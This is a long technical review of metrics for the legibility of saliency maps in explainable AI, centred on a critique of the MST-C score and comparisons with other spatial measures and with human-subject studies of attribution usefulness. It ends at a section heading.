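Mesgari and colleagues chose three pairs of maps to show what MST-C adds. All the maps come from SimCLR, and both maps in a pair come from the same method. The last column shows how many standard deviations each MST-C score is from the average for that method.

| Method | Simple statistic | MST-C | Distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Entropy 9.13 and 9.21 | 117.03 and 106.40 | −0.3 and −1.9 |
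| LRP-ε-γ-zᴮ | Sparseness 0.83 and 0.88 | 148.26 and 121.58 | +2.9 and −1.2 |
| LRP-ε-z⁺-flat | Effective Complexity 50,172 and 50,176 | 160.58 and 124.94 | +2.4 and −1.0 |

The entropy pair is weak evidence. The two maps' entropies, expressed as numbers of equally strong pixels, differ by 8%, and their MST-C scores differ by only slightly more, 10%. The same map also scores better on both measures, since lower entropy is supposed to be better.

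Sparseness is the best example because it ranks the two maps in the opposite order from MST-C. The more compact map is unusual, though, at almost three standard deviations above the average for its method.

The third pair has the largest gap in MST-C but is the least informative, because Effective Complexity was at its maximum of 50,176 for one map and 50,172 for the other. This version of the measure counts the attributions above a threshold, according to the description of Quantus on PyPI, so a higher threshold might have separated the two maps.

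All three examples also use MST-C itself to measure the difference that the simple statistics missed. Mesgari and colleagues add that the maps look different, but so do almost any two maps from different photographs. The examples include no judgement by people who do not know the scores, so they show only that two formulas can give different results. If such people found the maps with higher MST-C easier to make out, the pairs would be evidence about legibility.

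### Neighbours and threshold

A useful score should not depend too much on its settings, so Mesgari and colleagues first varied the number of neighbours from 0 to 1,500. The average scores began to settle at five neighbours, far below the recommended 500. With 500, the calculation took about 2.5 seconds per map, or roughly three hours for all 4,250 maps.

Because the average settles early, using few neighbours can make the calculation faster. The early settling also fits the finding that MST-C depends little on the number of separate groups. With few neighbours, the links can form separate pieces, and the score then leaves out the gaps between them. If leaving out the gaps barely changes the average, they can't contribute much when they are included.

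The threshold matters more. Mesgari and colleagues moved it from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so the program kept from 90% down to 10% of the pixels. The scores were fairly stable while most pixels remained, then diverged. Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LRP-ε fell quickly as the threshold became stricter, while Grad-CAM rose steeply on both classifiers. LRP-ε-z⁺-flat also rose on ResNet.

This pattern follows from the formula. If the program keeps 90% of the pixels, almost every map fills the image and scores close to 142. In a grainy map, a stricter threshold leaves larger gaps between the remaining pixels, while the hull stays nearly as large. In a Grad-CAM map, only the pixels around the peak of the blob remain, so the hull gets smaller and the pixels still touch.

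The order of the methods hardly changed, which supports using MST-C to rank them. The size of the gaps between their scores, however, depends as much on the threshold as on the maps. On ResNet, Grad-CAM scores 2.3 times as high as Integrated Gradients with the top 20% of pixels, but that ratio would be close to 1 with the top 90% and larger with the top 10%.

### Resolution

Mesgari and colleagues also used interpolation to resize the VGG-16 maps to widths between 16 and 512 pixels. The order of the methods again stayed almost the same. The gap between them narrowed at higher resolutions, mostly because scores fell for Grad-CAM and, to a lesser degree, for the LRP composites.

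They interpret this as evidence that leaving out the fine calculations in a network's early layers makes maps more compact. But part of the fall occurs simply because the hull cuts off a wider strip around the edge of a region when the pixels are large. A solid square covering about a fifth of the image scores roughly 385 on a grid 16 pixels wide and 318 on one 512 pixels wide, although it looks the same on the screen. This effect is smaller for grainy maps because they lack large solid regions.

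### Smoothing a map until the score peaks

The most revealing experiment varied the blur of LRP maps for VGG-16. Mesgari and colleagues applied the flat rule to the lowest k layers, rather than only the first. This k is unrelated to the number of neighbours. Each additional layer spreads the attribution more evenly over larger patches of the image, so the map changes from fine detail to a dense blob.

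The score was about 240 with zero or one flattened layer, rose to 258 with seven and peaked at 307.73 with ten. It then fell to about 260 with 14 and 19. The peak is higher than any average score for Grad-CAM and only 4% below the score for a solid square. Beyond ten layers, the attribution covered a larger area without becoming more cohesive, and the salient pixels had a fuzzy border.

Mesgari and colleagues, however, judged by eye that the map was best with around one flattened layer. This is the paper's only controlled series of maps in which visual judgement can be compared with the highest MST-C, and the two differ widely. The score rose by more than a quarter while, in the researchers' opinion, the map got worse.

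Their judgement is not entirely clear, because they list one flattened layer in the same passage as both the visual optimum and an example of a map that is too fine-grained. They may have meant that it was the best available compromise, or the two statements may contradict each other. They also do not say what made a map visually best. Someone who wants to recognise the parts of an aeroplane may prefer more detail than someone who only wants to find the marked region.

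With one flattened layer, the method should be identical to LRP-ε-z⁺-flat, but it scores 240 here, while LRP-ε-z⁺-flat averages 140 on VGG-16 in the main results. This is possibly because the scores are for only the aeroplane photograph shown with them, although the caption calls them averages. If so, the peak at ten layers might be elsewhere for other photographs. The scores would still disagree with visual judgement, but the evidence for that would be a single example.

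### The preference for blobs

Mesgari and colleagues acknowledge that MST-C seems to favour blob-like maps. They argue that these maps may be blurry and hard to understand but are still highly legible because they have large, connected areas and high contrast.

The reply fits the definition of legibility, which does not require understanding. But the formula ignores contrast, so a pale blob scores as high as a vivid one of the same shape. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the smoothing experiment. If blobs are the most legible maps, the researchers must have considered more than legibility when they judged that maps looked best with one flattened layer. It is then unclear what they were judging when they say elsewhere that MST-C agrees with their visual assessment.

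How much detail a map should have also depends on its purpose. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) give the example of a dermatologist checking whether a skin lesion has an irregular border, which can be a sign of cancer. They consider a coarse heatmap that marks only the general area of a mole fundamentally inadequate for this. Their own method, RefineCAM, uses a map from a deep layer to clean up a sharper but noisier one from a shallower layer, keeping fine detail while removing most of the noise.

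A ragged border barely affects MST-C, so the score would not reward a sharper outline, though it would not necessarily penalise one either. MST-C could rate these two maps equally even though one shows the dermatologist the border and the other hides it.

A map can also score high on MST-C without containing any information about the photograph. In *READ*, a control map that marks the centre of the frame for every video and model scores a perfect 1.00 on a similar measure, which counts how many strong cells have a strong neighbour. On MST-C, a program that drew the same solid square on every photograph would score 320, well above Grad-CAM. This is acceptable in a measure of legibility alone, since the square is easy to see, but developers who tune a method for a higher MST-C could end up with large smooth shapes that have little to do with the network.

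### Claims about perception without a test

Mesgari and colleagues claim in their abstract that MST-C is, to their knowledge, the first metric to capture these structural aspects of human perception, and that it quantifies which heatmaps are "perceived as legible by humans". They repeat in the conclusion that it distinguishes maps that people perceive as legible from those they do not. Among the limitations, however, they say that a user study to validate the link with perceived quality is future work.

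The paper therefore contains no measurement of human perception. Its evidence consists of earlier studies that did not test MST-C, correlations with other formulas, and maps that the researchers looked at themselves. This evidence shows that the score responds to scatter and spread, and that it ranks methods in line with the common impression that Grad-CAM maps are smooth and Integrated Gradients maps are noisy. But many formulas could produce the same ranking, including a simple measure of the difference between neighbouring pixels. It would be more useful to test whether MST-C predicts what viewers can make out when the answer isn't already obvious.

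The claim to be first should also be read narrowly. DFKI's catalogue credits the use of the smallest box around the marks to a 2017 paper by Fong and Vedaldi, so measures based on position are not new. Combining a spanning tree with a hull may well be new. Mesgari and colleagues mention neither human perception nor being first in the shorter abstract listed by BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, which describes their results more accurately.

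The researchers' own maps would be a good starting point for the missing study. Participants could see the LRP maps with one and with ten flattened layers, in random order and without scores, and draw the regions they made out. If different people drew much the same regions, and did so faster, for the ten-layer maps, then MST-C would be right where the researchers' visual judgment was wrong, at least about legibility. Testing randomly chosen pairs of maps with equal Sparseness but different MST-C would then show whether MST-C predicts anything that Sparseness does not.

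The paper is dated 31 March 2026, and no revised version, replication or use by another group seems to have appeared by early December. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, from November, compares its noise measures with existing measures of complexity, compressibility and sparsity but does not cite MST-C.

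## Other measures that take position into account

Most alternatives to MST-C come from outside explainable AI. Researchers have studied attributions using methods for estimating the noise in photographs, geographers' tests of whether neighbouring places have similar values, and measurements of how much a file shrinks when compressed. One group has also trained a model to predict how people would rate an explanation.

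### Noise between neighbouring pixels

The November 2026 paper *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* adapts two methods for estimating the noise in a photograph. It calls the resulting measures LINV-C and LINV-P, for log-inverse noise variance. Each score is −log₁₀(σ²), where σ² is the estimated noise variance, so a cleaner map scores higher.

LINV-C slides this filter over the map:

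```
 1  −2   1
−2   4  −2
 1  −2   1
```

At each position, the program multiplies the nine attributions under the filter by these weights and adds up the results. It then squares these responses and averages them:

σ² = Σ (response)² / (36 × (h − 2) × (w − 2))

The weights in every row and column add up to zero, so flat areas, even slopes and straight horizontal or vertical edges give no response. An isolated pixel with a value of 1 produces each of the nine weights once as the filter passes over it, and their squares add up to 36. A solid rectangle produces a response only at its corners, four values of 1 or −1 at each, so its total is 16. This holds for any rectangle that is at least two pixels wide and high and at least two pixels from the border of the image. A line one pixel wide has a total of 24.

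For the three 8-by-8 maps, the totals are 16 for the square (A), 576 for the dots (B) and 16 for the two bars (C), which give scores of 1.91, 0.35 and 1.91. The bars match the square only because they touch the border, where the filter misses half their corners. Away from the border of a larger image, their total would be 32, whether the gap was five pixels or fifty. LINV-C measures how fragmented a map is but not how far apart the fragments are. It also works well on the evenly marked forest that Klotz and colleagues described, because the filter doesn't respond to a uniform map.

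However, stripes one pixel wide that run the full height of the image produce no response from the filter either, so a barcode would count as perfectly clean. Diagonal edges produce a strong response at every step, so rotating a solid square of about 10,000 pixels by 45 degrees raises the total from 16 to about 5,700, although the shape is just as easy to see. Softer edges would reduce the difference.

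LINV-P cuts the map into small patches and uses principal component analysis to find patterns the patches share. A few patterns should account for most of the real structure, while noise adds about the same variance to all of them. LINV-P drops the strongest patterns until the mean of the remaining variances equals their median, and takes that value as the noise variance. Across six attribution methods and six networks, the average LINV-C and LINV-P scores never differ by more than 0.47, so the simpler filter, LINV-C, would usually be enough.

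Neither score corrects for scale. Doubling every attribution lowers LINV-C by 0.6, although the heatmap would look the same. This makes the paper's main result on noise harder to interpret, in which its own method, ERIG, beats the next best by 6.7 to 10.5 points. ERIG divides each change in the model's output among all the pixels, using positive weights that add up to 1 and mostly stay close to equal. Its attributions are therefore likely to be very small, and part of its lead may come from their size rather than from smoother maps.

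### The same maps in a different order

The paper's appendix ranks maps from the same six methods by several other measures. Three of the methods are variants of Integrated Gradients. IDGI weights each step by the squared gradient, Guided IG takes a path that avoids steep gradients, and Blur IG starts from a blurred photograph. The table gives the ranks for one network, ResNet101. A rank of 1 means the most concentrated, most compressible or cleanest map, depending on the measure.

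| Method | Gini index | Entropy of shares | Entropy of grey levels | JPEG size | LINV-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERIG | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| IDGI | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Guided IG | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Blur IG | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| SmoothGrad | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

SmoothGrad ranks second on LINV-C because averaging removes fine speckle, but last on three other measures because averaging leaves the attribution spread widely over the image. IDGI ranks first on the Gini index because a few of its pixels have extremely large values, although the rest of the map is still noisy.

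Guided IG ranks second on the Gini index and last on the entropy of shares, although both are meant to measure concentration. The paper computed the two measures on different versions of the maps. Guided IG's entropy is 99.8% of the maximum, and shares that even could not have a Gini index much above 0.2, yet the printed index is 0.80. The entropy comes from a greyscale picture, in which an attribution of zero may appear as mid-grey instead of black. Map preparation therefore explains some of the disagreement, but not all of it, because the two entropies and the JPEG size use the same greyscale picture and still rank SmoothGrad differently.

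To validate LINV, the paper compares it with three measures of stability, which record how much a map changes when the photograph changes slightly. These comparisons do not involve viewers' judgements. LINV's rank correlation with two of the measures is 0.91 to 0.93, but neither they nor LINV correct for scale. The third measure does correct for scale, and its rank correlation with LINV-C is only 0.52, or 0.17 when ERIG is left out.

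### File size

A map that can be described in one sentence should be easy to take in. Kolmogorov complexity measures description length exactly, as the length of the shortest program that produces a given file. No algorithm can compute it for every file, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper bound, because the original can be rebuilt from it. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) explains this bound for collections of images.

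Compression can separate regular dots from random speckle. If a fifth of the pixels in a black-and-white map of 224 by 224 pixels are marked and form a solid rectangle, a few bytes can record its position and size. A regular grid of dots also has a short description, since one rule places them all. If the marked pixels lie at random, no lossless compression can bring the average file below about 4.5 kilobytes. Separating regular dots from speckle in this way seems closer to how people see them than the low scores that both MST-C and LINV-C give to regular dots.

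JPEG, the usual format for photographs, cuts a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, most heavily for the fine ones, and patterns that round to zero take up almost no space. A smooth block needs only a few coarse patterns, while a speckled block keeps many fine ones because its neighbouring pixels are only weakly related.

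JPEG also needs fine patterns to represent sharp edges, so it would have made files of line drawings unfairly large. *SketchXplain* therefore used the newer JPEG XL format to compare line drawings with heatmaps. Even among heatmaps, a blurred blob usually makes a smaller JPEG file than the same blob with a crisp outline, although the crisp outline is probably easier to see.

Researchers have measured heatmaps by their compressed file size for over a decade. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) argues that a good heatmap should compress better than a noisy one because it marks only the relevant regions. On SUN397, a collection of photographs of scenes, the average file was 154 KB for LRP, 166 KB for deconvolution and 183 KB for plain sensitivity maps. The paper's test of faithfulness ranked the three methods in the same order, but agreement on three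 methods does not make file size a test of correctness.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) is more cautious, treating a heatmap's compressed size as suggestive of grouped pixels but incomplete on its own. The paper calls a network feature local if it responds to few pixels and these lie close together. It measures the first condition with a sparsity formula and uses the heatmap's compressed size, divided by its uncompressed size, as a proxy for the second.

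One reason to use measures that take position into account is that compressed file size hardly reflects spread. Moving two halves of a square apart changes only a few coordinates, which adds almost nothing to the file. The size also depends on the colormap, on clipping and on whether the photograph shows through, so comparisons need the same display settings. The choice of compressor seems to matter less. In *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, rankings of image collections by different compressors correlated at about 0.80 to 0.95.

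### Total variation

Total variation adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, horizontally and vertically:

TV = Σ |a(r, c + 1) − a(r, c)| + Σ |a(r + 1, c) − a(r, c)|

Here a(r, c) is the attribution in row r and column c. In a map of zeros and ones, total variation is the combined length of all the outlines, excluding any part along the image border. A solid square of 100 by 100 pixels has a total variation of 400. Moving its four corner pixels to the corners of the image raises this by 2%, to 408, whereas a similar move cut the MST-C score by more than half.

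Blurring speckle lowers the score because it flattens the peaks and troughs, but blurring an edge does not, because a gradual slope from 0 to 1 adds up to the same total as a sharp step.

Papers on saliency maps have adapted the formula in several ways. *Smooth Deep Saliency* first processes each map so that the measure reflects only the noise, not its scale, a correction that LINV lacks. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) repeatedly blurs and shrinks the map until it is smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, computing the average total variation each time. Fine speckle should fade in the first few rounds, while broad patches remain.

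*Calibrate to Interpret* (2022) turns the map into black and white before measuring it. It uses Otsu's method, which chooses the threshold that makes the values within each of the two groups as similar as possible. The number of salient pixels can then differ from map to map, so when a map has only a small bright object, faint noise need not be counted as salient too, as it is when MST-C selects a fixed 20% of pixels.

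Unusually, the same paper openly presents total variation as a measure of readability. It assumes that people find smooth maps easier to understand because such maps tend to show structures they recognise. It finds that calibration, which adjusts a model's confidence to match how often it is right, lowers the total variation of some methods' maps and leaves the others unaffected. It concludes from this that calibrated models have more readable maps. That conclusion depends on the assumption about smooth maps, which total variation cannot test.

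A related measure, the boundary mass ratio in *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026), is the share of the retained attribution that lies on the edge of the marked area. If all salient pixels are equally strong, the ratio is about 4% for the 100-by-100 square, 22% for ten stripes of 10 by 100 pixels, and 100% for isolated dots. The paper pairs it with local entropy, the average entropy within small patches of the map. Shuffling the pixels inside a patch leaves local entropy unchanged, so it is only partly sensitive to position.

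### Connected regions

Counting the separate regions in a map is the most direct measure of clustering, but the count depends on what "connected" means. The black squares of a chessboard form 32 regions if pixels must share a side, and a single region if touching at a corner is enough. In a grainy map, each of the thousands of specks also adds as much to the count as the one region a viewer notices.

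*SSplain* (2025) therefore measures only the largest region. It explains a classifier for retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies that affects the blood vessels of the retina. A program adds the image's pixels back step by step, links neighbouring ones and counts how many belong to the largest connected piece. It then divides this number by the same count for the full image:

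ratio = (pixels in the largest piece at step s) / (pixels in the largest piece of the full image)

A high ratio means the explanation shows whole vessels instead of fragments. The measure suits long, branching shapes, which would get a low MST-C score because of their large hull. However, a single missing pixel can cut a vessel in two and halve the ratio, even though a viewer would barely notice the gap.

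### Moran's I

Moran's I comes from the statistics of maps in the geographical sense. It measures whether neighbouring places have similar values:

I = (N / Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ) × Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (aᵢ − ā)(aⱼ − ā) / Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)²

N is the number of pixels, ā is the average attribution, and wᵢⱼ is 1 if pixels i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. A pair of neighbours raises the score if both are above average or both are below it, and lowers the score if one is above and the other below. Multiplying all attributions by the same number does not change the score.

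If neighbours are pixels that share a side, map A scores 0.71, map C 0.62 and map B −0.33. A random arrangement would score close to zero. Map B scores below zero because none of its dots touch, which would rarely happen by chance.

*Vision-based Deep Learning Analysis of Unordered Biomedical Tabular Datasets* (2026) applies the formula to attributions for medical tables rather than photographs. It gives each column a learned position on a plane and checks whether columns with high attributions lie close together. As a baseline, it shuffles the attributions over the same positions many times and recomputes I each time. Sparseness and entropy would not change under this shuffling. For a photograph, this comparison would be of little use, because almost any saliency map with 50,176 pixels probably has more structure than a random one. The size of I would be more informative.

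That size depends heavily on resolution. Enlarging each pixel of map B to a block of 28 by 28 pixels leaves the picture looking the same but raises its score from −0.33 to 0.96, because most neighbouring pixels then lie within the same block. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) warns that Sparseness has a similar problem. LIME and Grad-CAM can score as sparser simply because LIME starts from large segments and Grad-CAM from a 7-by-7 grid. The problem is worse for measures that compare adjacent pixels, since enlarging a coarse grid makes nearly all adjacent pixels alike.

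The table shows the values of four of these measures for simple shapes in a 224 by 224 image. Each shape has roughly 10,000 salient pixels with a value of 1, and all other pixels are 0.

| Arrangement | LINV-C | Total variation | Regions | Moran's I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, 100 by 100 | 5.04 | 400 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Similar square turned by 45 degrees | 2.50 | 564 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Frame around the edge, 12 pixels thick | 5.04 | 800 | 1 | 0.96 |
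| Two bars, each 50 by 100 | 4.74 | 600 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Ten stripes, each 10 by 100 | 4.04 | 2,200 | 10 | 0.93 |
| One pixel in five, evenly scattered | 0.95 | about 40,000 | about 10,000 | −0.25 |

Unlike MST-C, all four measures distinguish the two bars from the ten stripes. None would change if the two bars moved closer together or further apart.

### Predicting what people would say

Another approach is to collect ratings from people and train a program to reproduce them. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues did this in the PASTA project, described in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024; published version March 2026). They used 1,000 images from four datasets and 20 explanation methods, some of which produce saliency maps while others list concepts such as "has wheels". Twenty-four people, trained under a protocol that a psychologist helped to design, gave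 about 633,000 ratings, or roughly 26,000 each.

Five people answered six questions about each explanation. The first four were about whether it matched how they would explain the predicted class themselves, whether they could trust it, whether it was easy to understand, and whether people of any background could understand it. The last two were about how much the explanation changed when the image changed. The question about whether it was easy to understand comes closest to legibility, though it also covers the later steps of reading and interpreting. Kazmierczak and colleagues point out that a map highlighting a dog to explain the prediction "cat" can be clear and still make no sense.

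A vision-language model, which has learned to match pictures with text, turns the photograph and its heatmap into a list of numbers. A small network converts this list into a predicted rating for the saliency map. The network is trained to predict the most common of the five human ratings. The test images and explanation methods do not appear in the training data.

The table shows how well the predictions agree with that most common rating, measured by quadratic weighted kappa. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Large errors lower kappa more than small ones.

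| Question | Best model | One human rater |
|---|---|---|
| Matches my own explanation | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Can be trusted | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Easy to understand | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Understandable to people of any background | 0.23 | 0.75 |

The human figures are somewhat too high because each rater's own vote helps decide the most common rating. Even so, the model is weakest on "easy to understand", the question a measure of legibility would need it for, and its agreement there is about a third of a person's. Raters also agreed less with one another on that question, which gives a model less to learn from.

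Kazmierczak and colleagues used the version trained on the first question for all their applications. They observed that this score favours large heatmaps, whereas MST-C favours small ones. This preference, like the tolerance for extra marks in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, concerns how well the marks match the object, not how easy the marks are to make out.

The score seems to respond to clutter. For methods based on a network's internal activations, it fell as the network grew, and the example images for larger networks show stray marks in the background. Guided Backpropagation, a pixel-level method absent from the training data, scored 1.85, compared with 3.15 for Grad-CAM and 3.11 for RISE, which hides random parts of the image. An earlier benchmark of human expectations also ranks Guided Backpropagation last of the three, but it puts RISE well ahead of Grad-CAM, so it only partly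 supports Kazmierczak and colleagues' claim that the two rankings agree.

### What makes a chart look complex

Two studies from 2025 tested whether image measures predict how complex people find charts and scientific visualizations. For *What Makes a Visualization Image Complex?*, Chu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) showed 349 people pairs of images and asked which was more complex, meaning more detailed or intricate. They used the 27,571 choices to calculate a complexity score for each of the 1,800 images in their collection, VisComplexity2K.

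A statistical model combining twelve measures explained 41% of the variation in the scores. Edge density, the share of pixels on an edge, contributed most (a coefficient of 0.36), followed by the number of distinct colours (0.28) and the density of corners (0.24). Compressed file size and the entropy of grey levels did not contribute significantly once the other measures were included.

This indirectly supports total variation and LINV-C, which respond to edges and corners. The support is weaker for the images most like saliency maps, the 185 heatmaps with continuous colours, where only feature congestion was significant. Feature congestion estimates how much colour, contrast and orientation vary from place to place, and so how hard it would be to add a new item that stands out. Applying it to saliency maps would be a sensible next step, since it is the only measure here with support from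 human judgements of heatmaps.

*Eye of the Beholder* (2025) found image measures much less useful. Its 318 participants rated 640 charts from the internet on a scale from 1 to 10. The correlation with the ratings was 0.02 for entropy and 0.19 for subband entropy, which measures irregularity at several levels of detail. For feature congestion it was 0.01, or 0.21 without one extreme outlier, and even 0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the ratings.

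Features that a researcher coded by hand explained 49% of the variance. Lines connecting items, as in a network diagram, raised the rating by about 2 points. Three-dimensional effects raised it by 1.2, and a sufficient legend or description lowered it by 0.9. Familiarity probably mattered too. Pie charts averaged 2.2, while parallel coordinate plots, which few people know, received the highest ratings.

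Much of this does not carry over to saliency maps. They seldom contain text or connecting lines, and the colormap largely fixes their colours. Viewers who compare saliency maps are also looking at one type of picture, so familiarity should vary less between maps than between a pie chart and a network diagram. Image measures might therefore work better on saliency maps than they did on mixed charts. However, a heatmap over a photograph also contains the photograph's edges, which add to edge density but give no information about the marks.

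A saliency map can also have low complexity and still be hard to read. Sundararajan and colleagues' literal display of the fireboat would probably have counted as simple, although it left the boat dark.

*Eye of the Beholder* also asked GPT-4o mini, a vision-language model from 2024, to rate the same charts without any examples. The paper concludes from a t-test with p below 0.001 that the model can estimate human ratings. But a t-test compares averages, and a p-value that low means the model's average rating differed from people's. The paper interprets its tests of feature extraction the same way, counting the model as successful on the eight of eleven features where its answers differed significantly from the human coding. A plot does show the two sets of ratings rising together, with some outliers. To find out whether a current model could rate the legibility of heatmaps, researchers would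 have to check whether it ranks them in the same order as viewers do.

### Which measure registers what

The table shows which properties of a map can change each measure's score. The PASTA score comes from a trained network, so its row is based only on how the score behaves.

| Measure | Spread | Clustering | Cohesion | Concentration of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness, entropy of shares | No | No | No | Yes |
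| LINV-C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compressed file size | Hardly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Total variation | No | Partly, through longer outlines | Yes | No |
| Boundary mass ratio | No | Partly, through longer outlines | Yes | Partly |
| Number of regions | No | Yes | Only whether pixels touch | No |
| Moran's I | No | Slightly | Yes | No |
| MST-C | Yes | Hardly | Yes | No |
| PASTA score | Favours large marks | Unknown | Probably | Unknown |

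## Whether more legible maps help people understand a model

People use saliency maps to learn about a model, so the value of a legible map depends on whether it helps them do so. Studies with users test this in several ways that are easy to confuse:

- Preference: which map people choose, or how satisfied they say they are with it.
- Speed: how long they take to read a map or answer a question about it.
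- Trust: how willing they say they are to rely on the map or the model.
- Prediction: how often they correctly say what the model will do with a new image.

Of these measures, only prediction shows what people have learned about the model. Someone can like a map, read it quickly and trust the model, yet misunderstand how the model works.

### Learning to predict a classifier

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to measure prediction. They analysed responses from the 723 who passed a practice round, a quiz on the instructions and several check questions.

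Each participant worked on one task, in three rounds. In each round, they studied five images, each shown with the classifier's output and, in most groups, a saliency map. They then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images shown without maps, making 21 predictions in all. Colin and colleagues withheld the maps during the tests because a map can reveal the output. If a method drew a different symbol for each class, people could predict perfectly without learning anything about the classifier.

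Each task had eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups saw maps from different attribution methods, and one saw no maps. The last group saw control maps, which mark what stands out to the eye in a photograph and do not depend on the classifier.

The three tasks posed different problems:

- Huskies and wolves: the classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and people had to discover this bias.
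- Leaves: the classifier separated two plant families whose leaves are hard to tell apart by shape. It seemed to use the veins or the edges of the leaves.
- Foxes: a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and people had to work out when it would do so.

In the husky and fox tasks, the classifier was wrong about half of the images shown, so recognising the animal was no help. The usefulness score compares accuracy with and without maps, averaged over the three rounds:

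usefulness = accuracy after training with maps / accuracy after training without maps

A score of 1 means that the maps made no difference. An asterisk marks methods that did significantly better than no maps.

| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
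| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

People who trained with Grad-CAM maps predicted the husky classifier's output correctly 82.5% of the time, compared with 61.6% for people without maps. Scores from different tasks are not directly comparable, because the highest possible score depends on how accurate people are without maps. In the leaf task, people without maps were right 75.2% of the time, so perfect predictions would give a score of only 1.33.

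SmoothGrad was the only method that helped significantly in two tasks, and Colin and colleagues call it the most useful overall. They also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, because the control maps scored below 1 in the husky task. But the control maps scored 1.02 in the leaf task, so the claim does not hold in general.

### Coarse maps for a background, fine maps for a leaf

Plain gradients tied for last among the six methods in the husky task but tied for first in the leaf task. Grad-CAM was clearly the best in the husky task, but in the leaf task it was not significantly better than showing no maps.

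Colin and colleagues hypothesize that this reversal occurs because a map works best when its level of detail matches the feature the model uses. A patch of snow is large, so a Grad-CAM blob shows it well. A plain gradient map breaks the same patch into many specks, so a viewer cannot tell whether the model uses the whole patch or some combination of details within it. Veins and leaf edges are thin, so a blob covers their surroundings too.

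The evidence is much stronger for the huskies than for the leaves. In the husky task, the Grad-CAM group beat the plain gradient group by 17 percentage points, or about three and a half of the 21 test images. In the leaf task, the plain gradient group was ahead by two points, less than half an image, and both groups scored 82.4% in the last round. Colin and colleagues report significance tests only against the group without maps, so their results do not show that plain gradients were better than Grad-CAM for leaves. The two methods also compute importance differently, so the maps' level of detail was not the only thing that varied.

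The closest comparison is between plain gradients and their smoothed version, SmoothGrad. In the husky task, accuracy was 65.6% with plain gradients and 74.0% with SmoothGrad. In the leaf task, it was 85% with both. Less speckle seems to have helped when the model used a large area, but not when it used fine detail. MST-C would probably rank Grad-CAM well above plain gradients in both tasks, which fits the husky result but not the leaf result.

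A few other studies found similar results. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies from 52 publications. In one, by Achtibat and colleagues, people had to say whether a model relied on an artefact in its data. Grad-CAM maps helped them, but people who saw Integrated Gradients maps did no better than chance. In another, chess players chose better moves with one kind of map and worse moves with two others, which marked either too many positions or too few.

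In a 2024 study by Famiglini and colleagues, also covered in the review, radiologists diagnosed bone fractures more accurately with detailed maps than with maps that marked broad areas, but only the more experienced radiologists benefited. The less experienced ones did better with ordinary heatmaps than with maps that used red and blue to show whether a fracture was present. A fracture can be a thin line, so the advantage of detailed maps fits the idea that a map's detail should match the feature. Experience may matter because, as Müller suggests, experts are better at inferring what a problem is from where it lies.

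### Why no map helped with the foxes

In the fox task, no method beat having no explanation, and Grad-CAM had the lowest score. Colin and colleagues considered three possible reasons.

Neither low faithfulness to the classifier nor high complexity appears to explain why the fox task differed from the other two. The maps' faithfulness scores were not unusually low for the foxes, and across the other two tasks the most faithful methods were, if anything, slightly less useful. The maps' compressed file sizes, used to measure complexity, were not unusual for the fox task either.

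Colin and colleagues favour the explanation that a saliency map shows where to look but not what matters there. If a map marks a fox's ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to pointed tips, a wide base or something else. This limitation matters most when the two classes look alike in the marked places.

To test this, Colin and colleagues cut out patches around the most strongly marked points and compared the patches from the two classes. They measured similarity with a neural-network score that approximates human judgements and would be 1 for identical patches. The scores were 0.24 to 0.31 for the huskies and wolves and 0.38 to 0.41 for the foxes, depending on the method. They suggest that maps may stop being useful once the patches are too similar.

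A single cut-off doesn't fit the study's own results. Integrated Gradients maps of the leaves had a similarity score of 0.411, higher than any method's score on the foxes, yet they significantly improved people's predictions. The study had only three tasks, so something else about the foxes could also explain the failure.

Other research still supports the general idea. Müller found six studies that combined saliency maps with information about what the model detected in the marked area, such as similar images from its training data. In all six, the combination helped people more than maps alone. If the missing information is about what matters in the marked area, more compact fox maps would not supply it.

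The same reasoning may explain why the quality of a map often makes little difference. In one study from the review, people guessed the ages of faces equally well with normal and distorted maps. Müller argues that maps help mainly when a task depends on knowing where something is. A measure of legibility is unlikely to predict how well people do on a task where even a badly distorted map does no harm.

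### Measured complexity and what people learn

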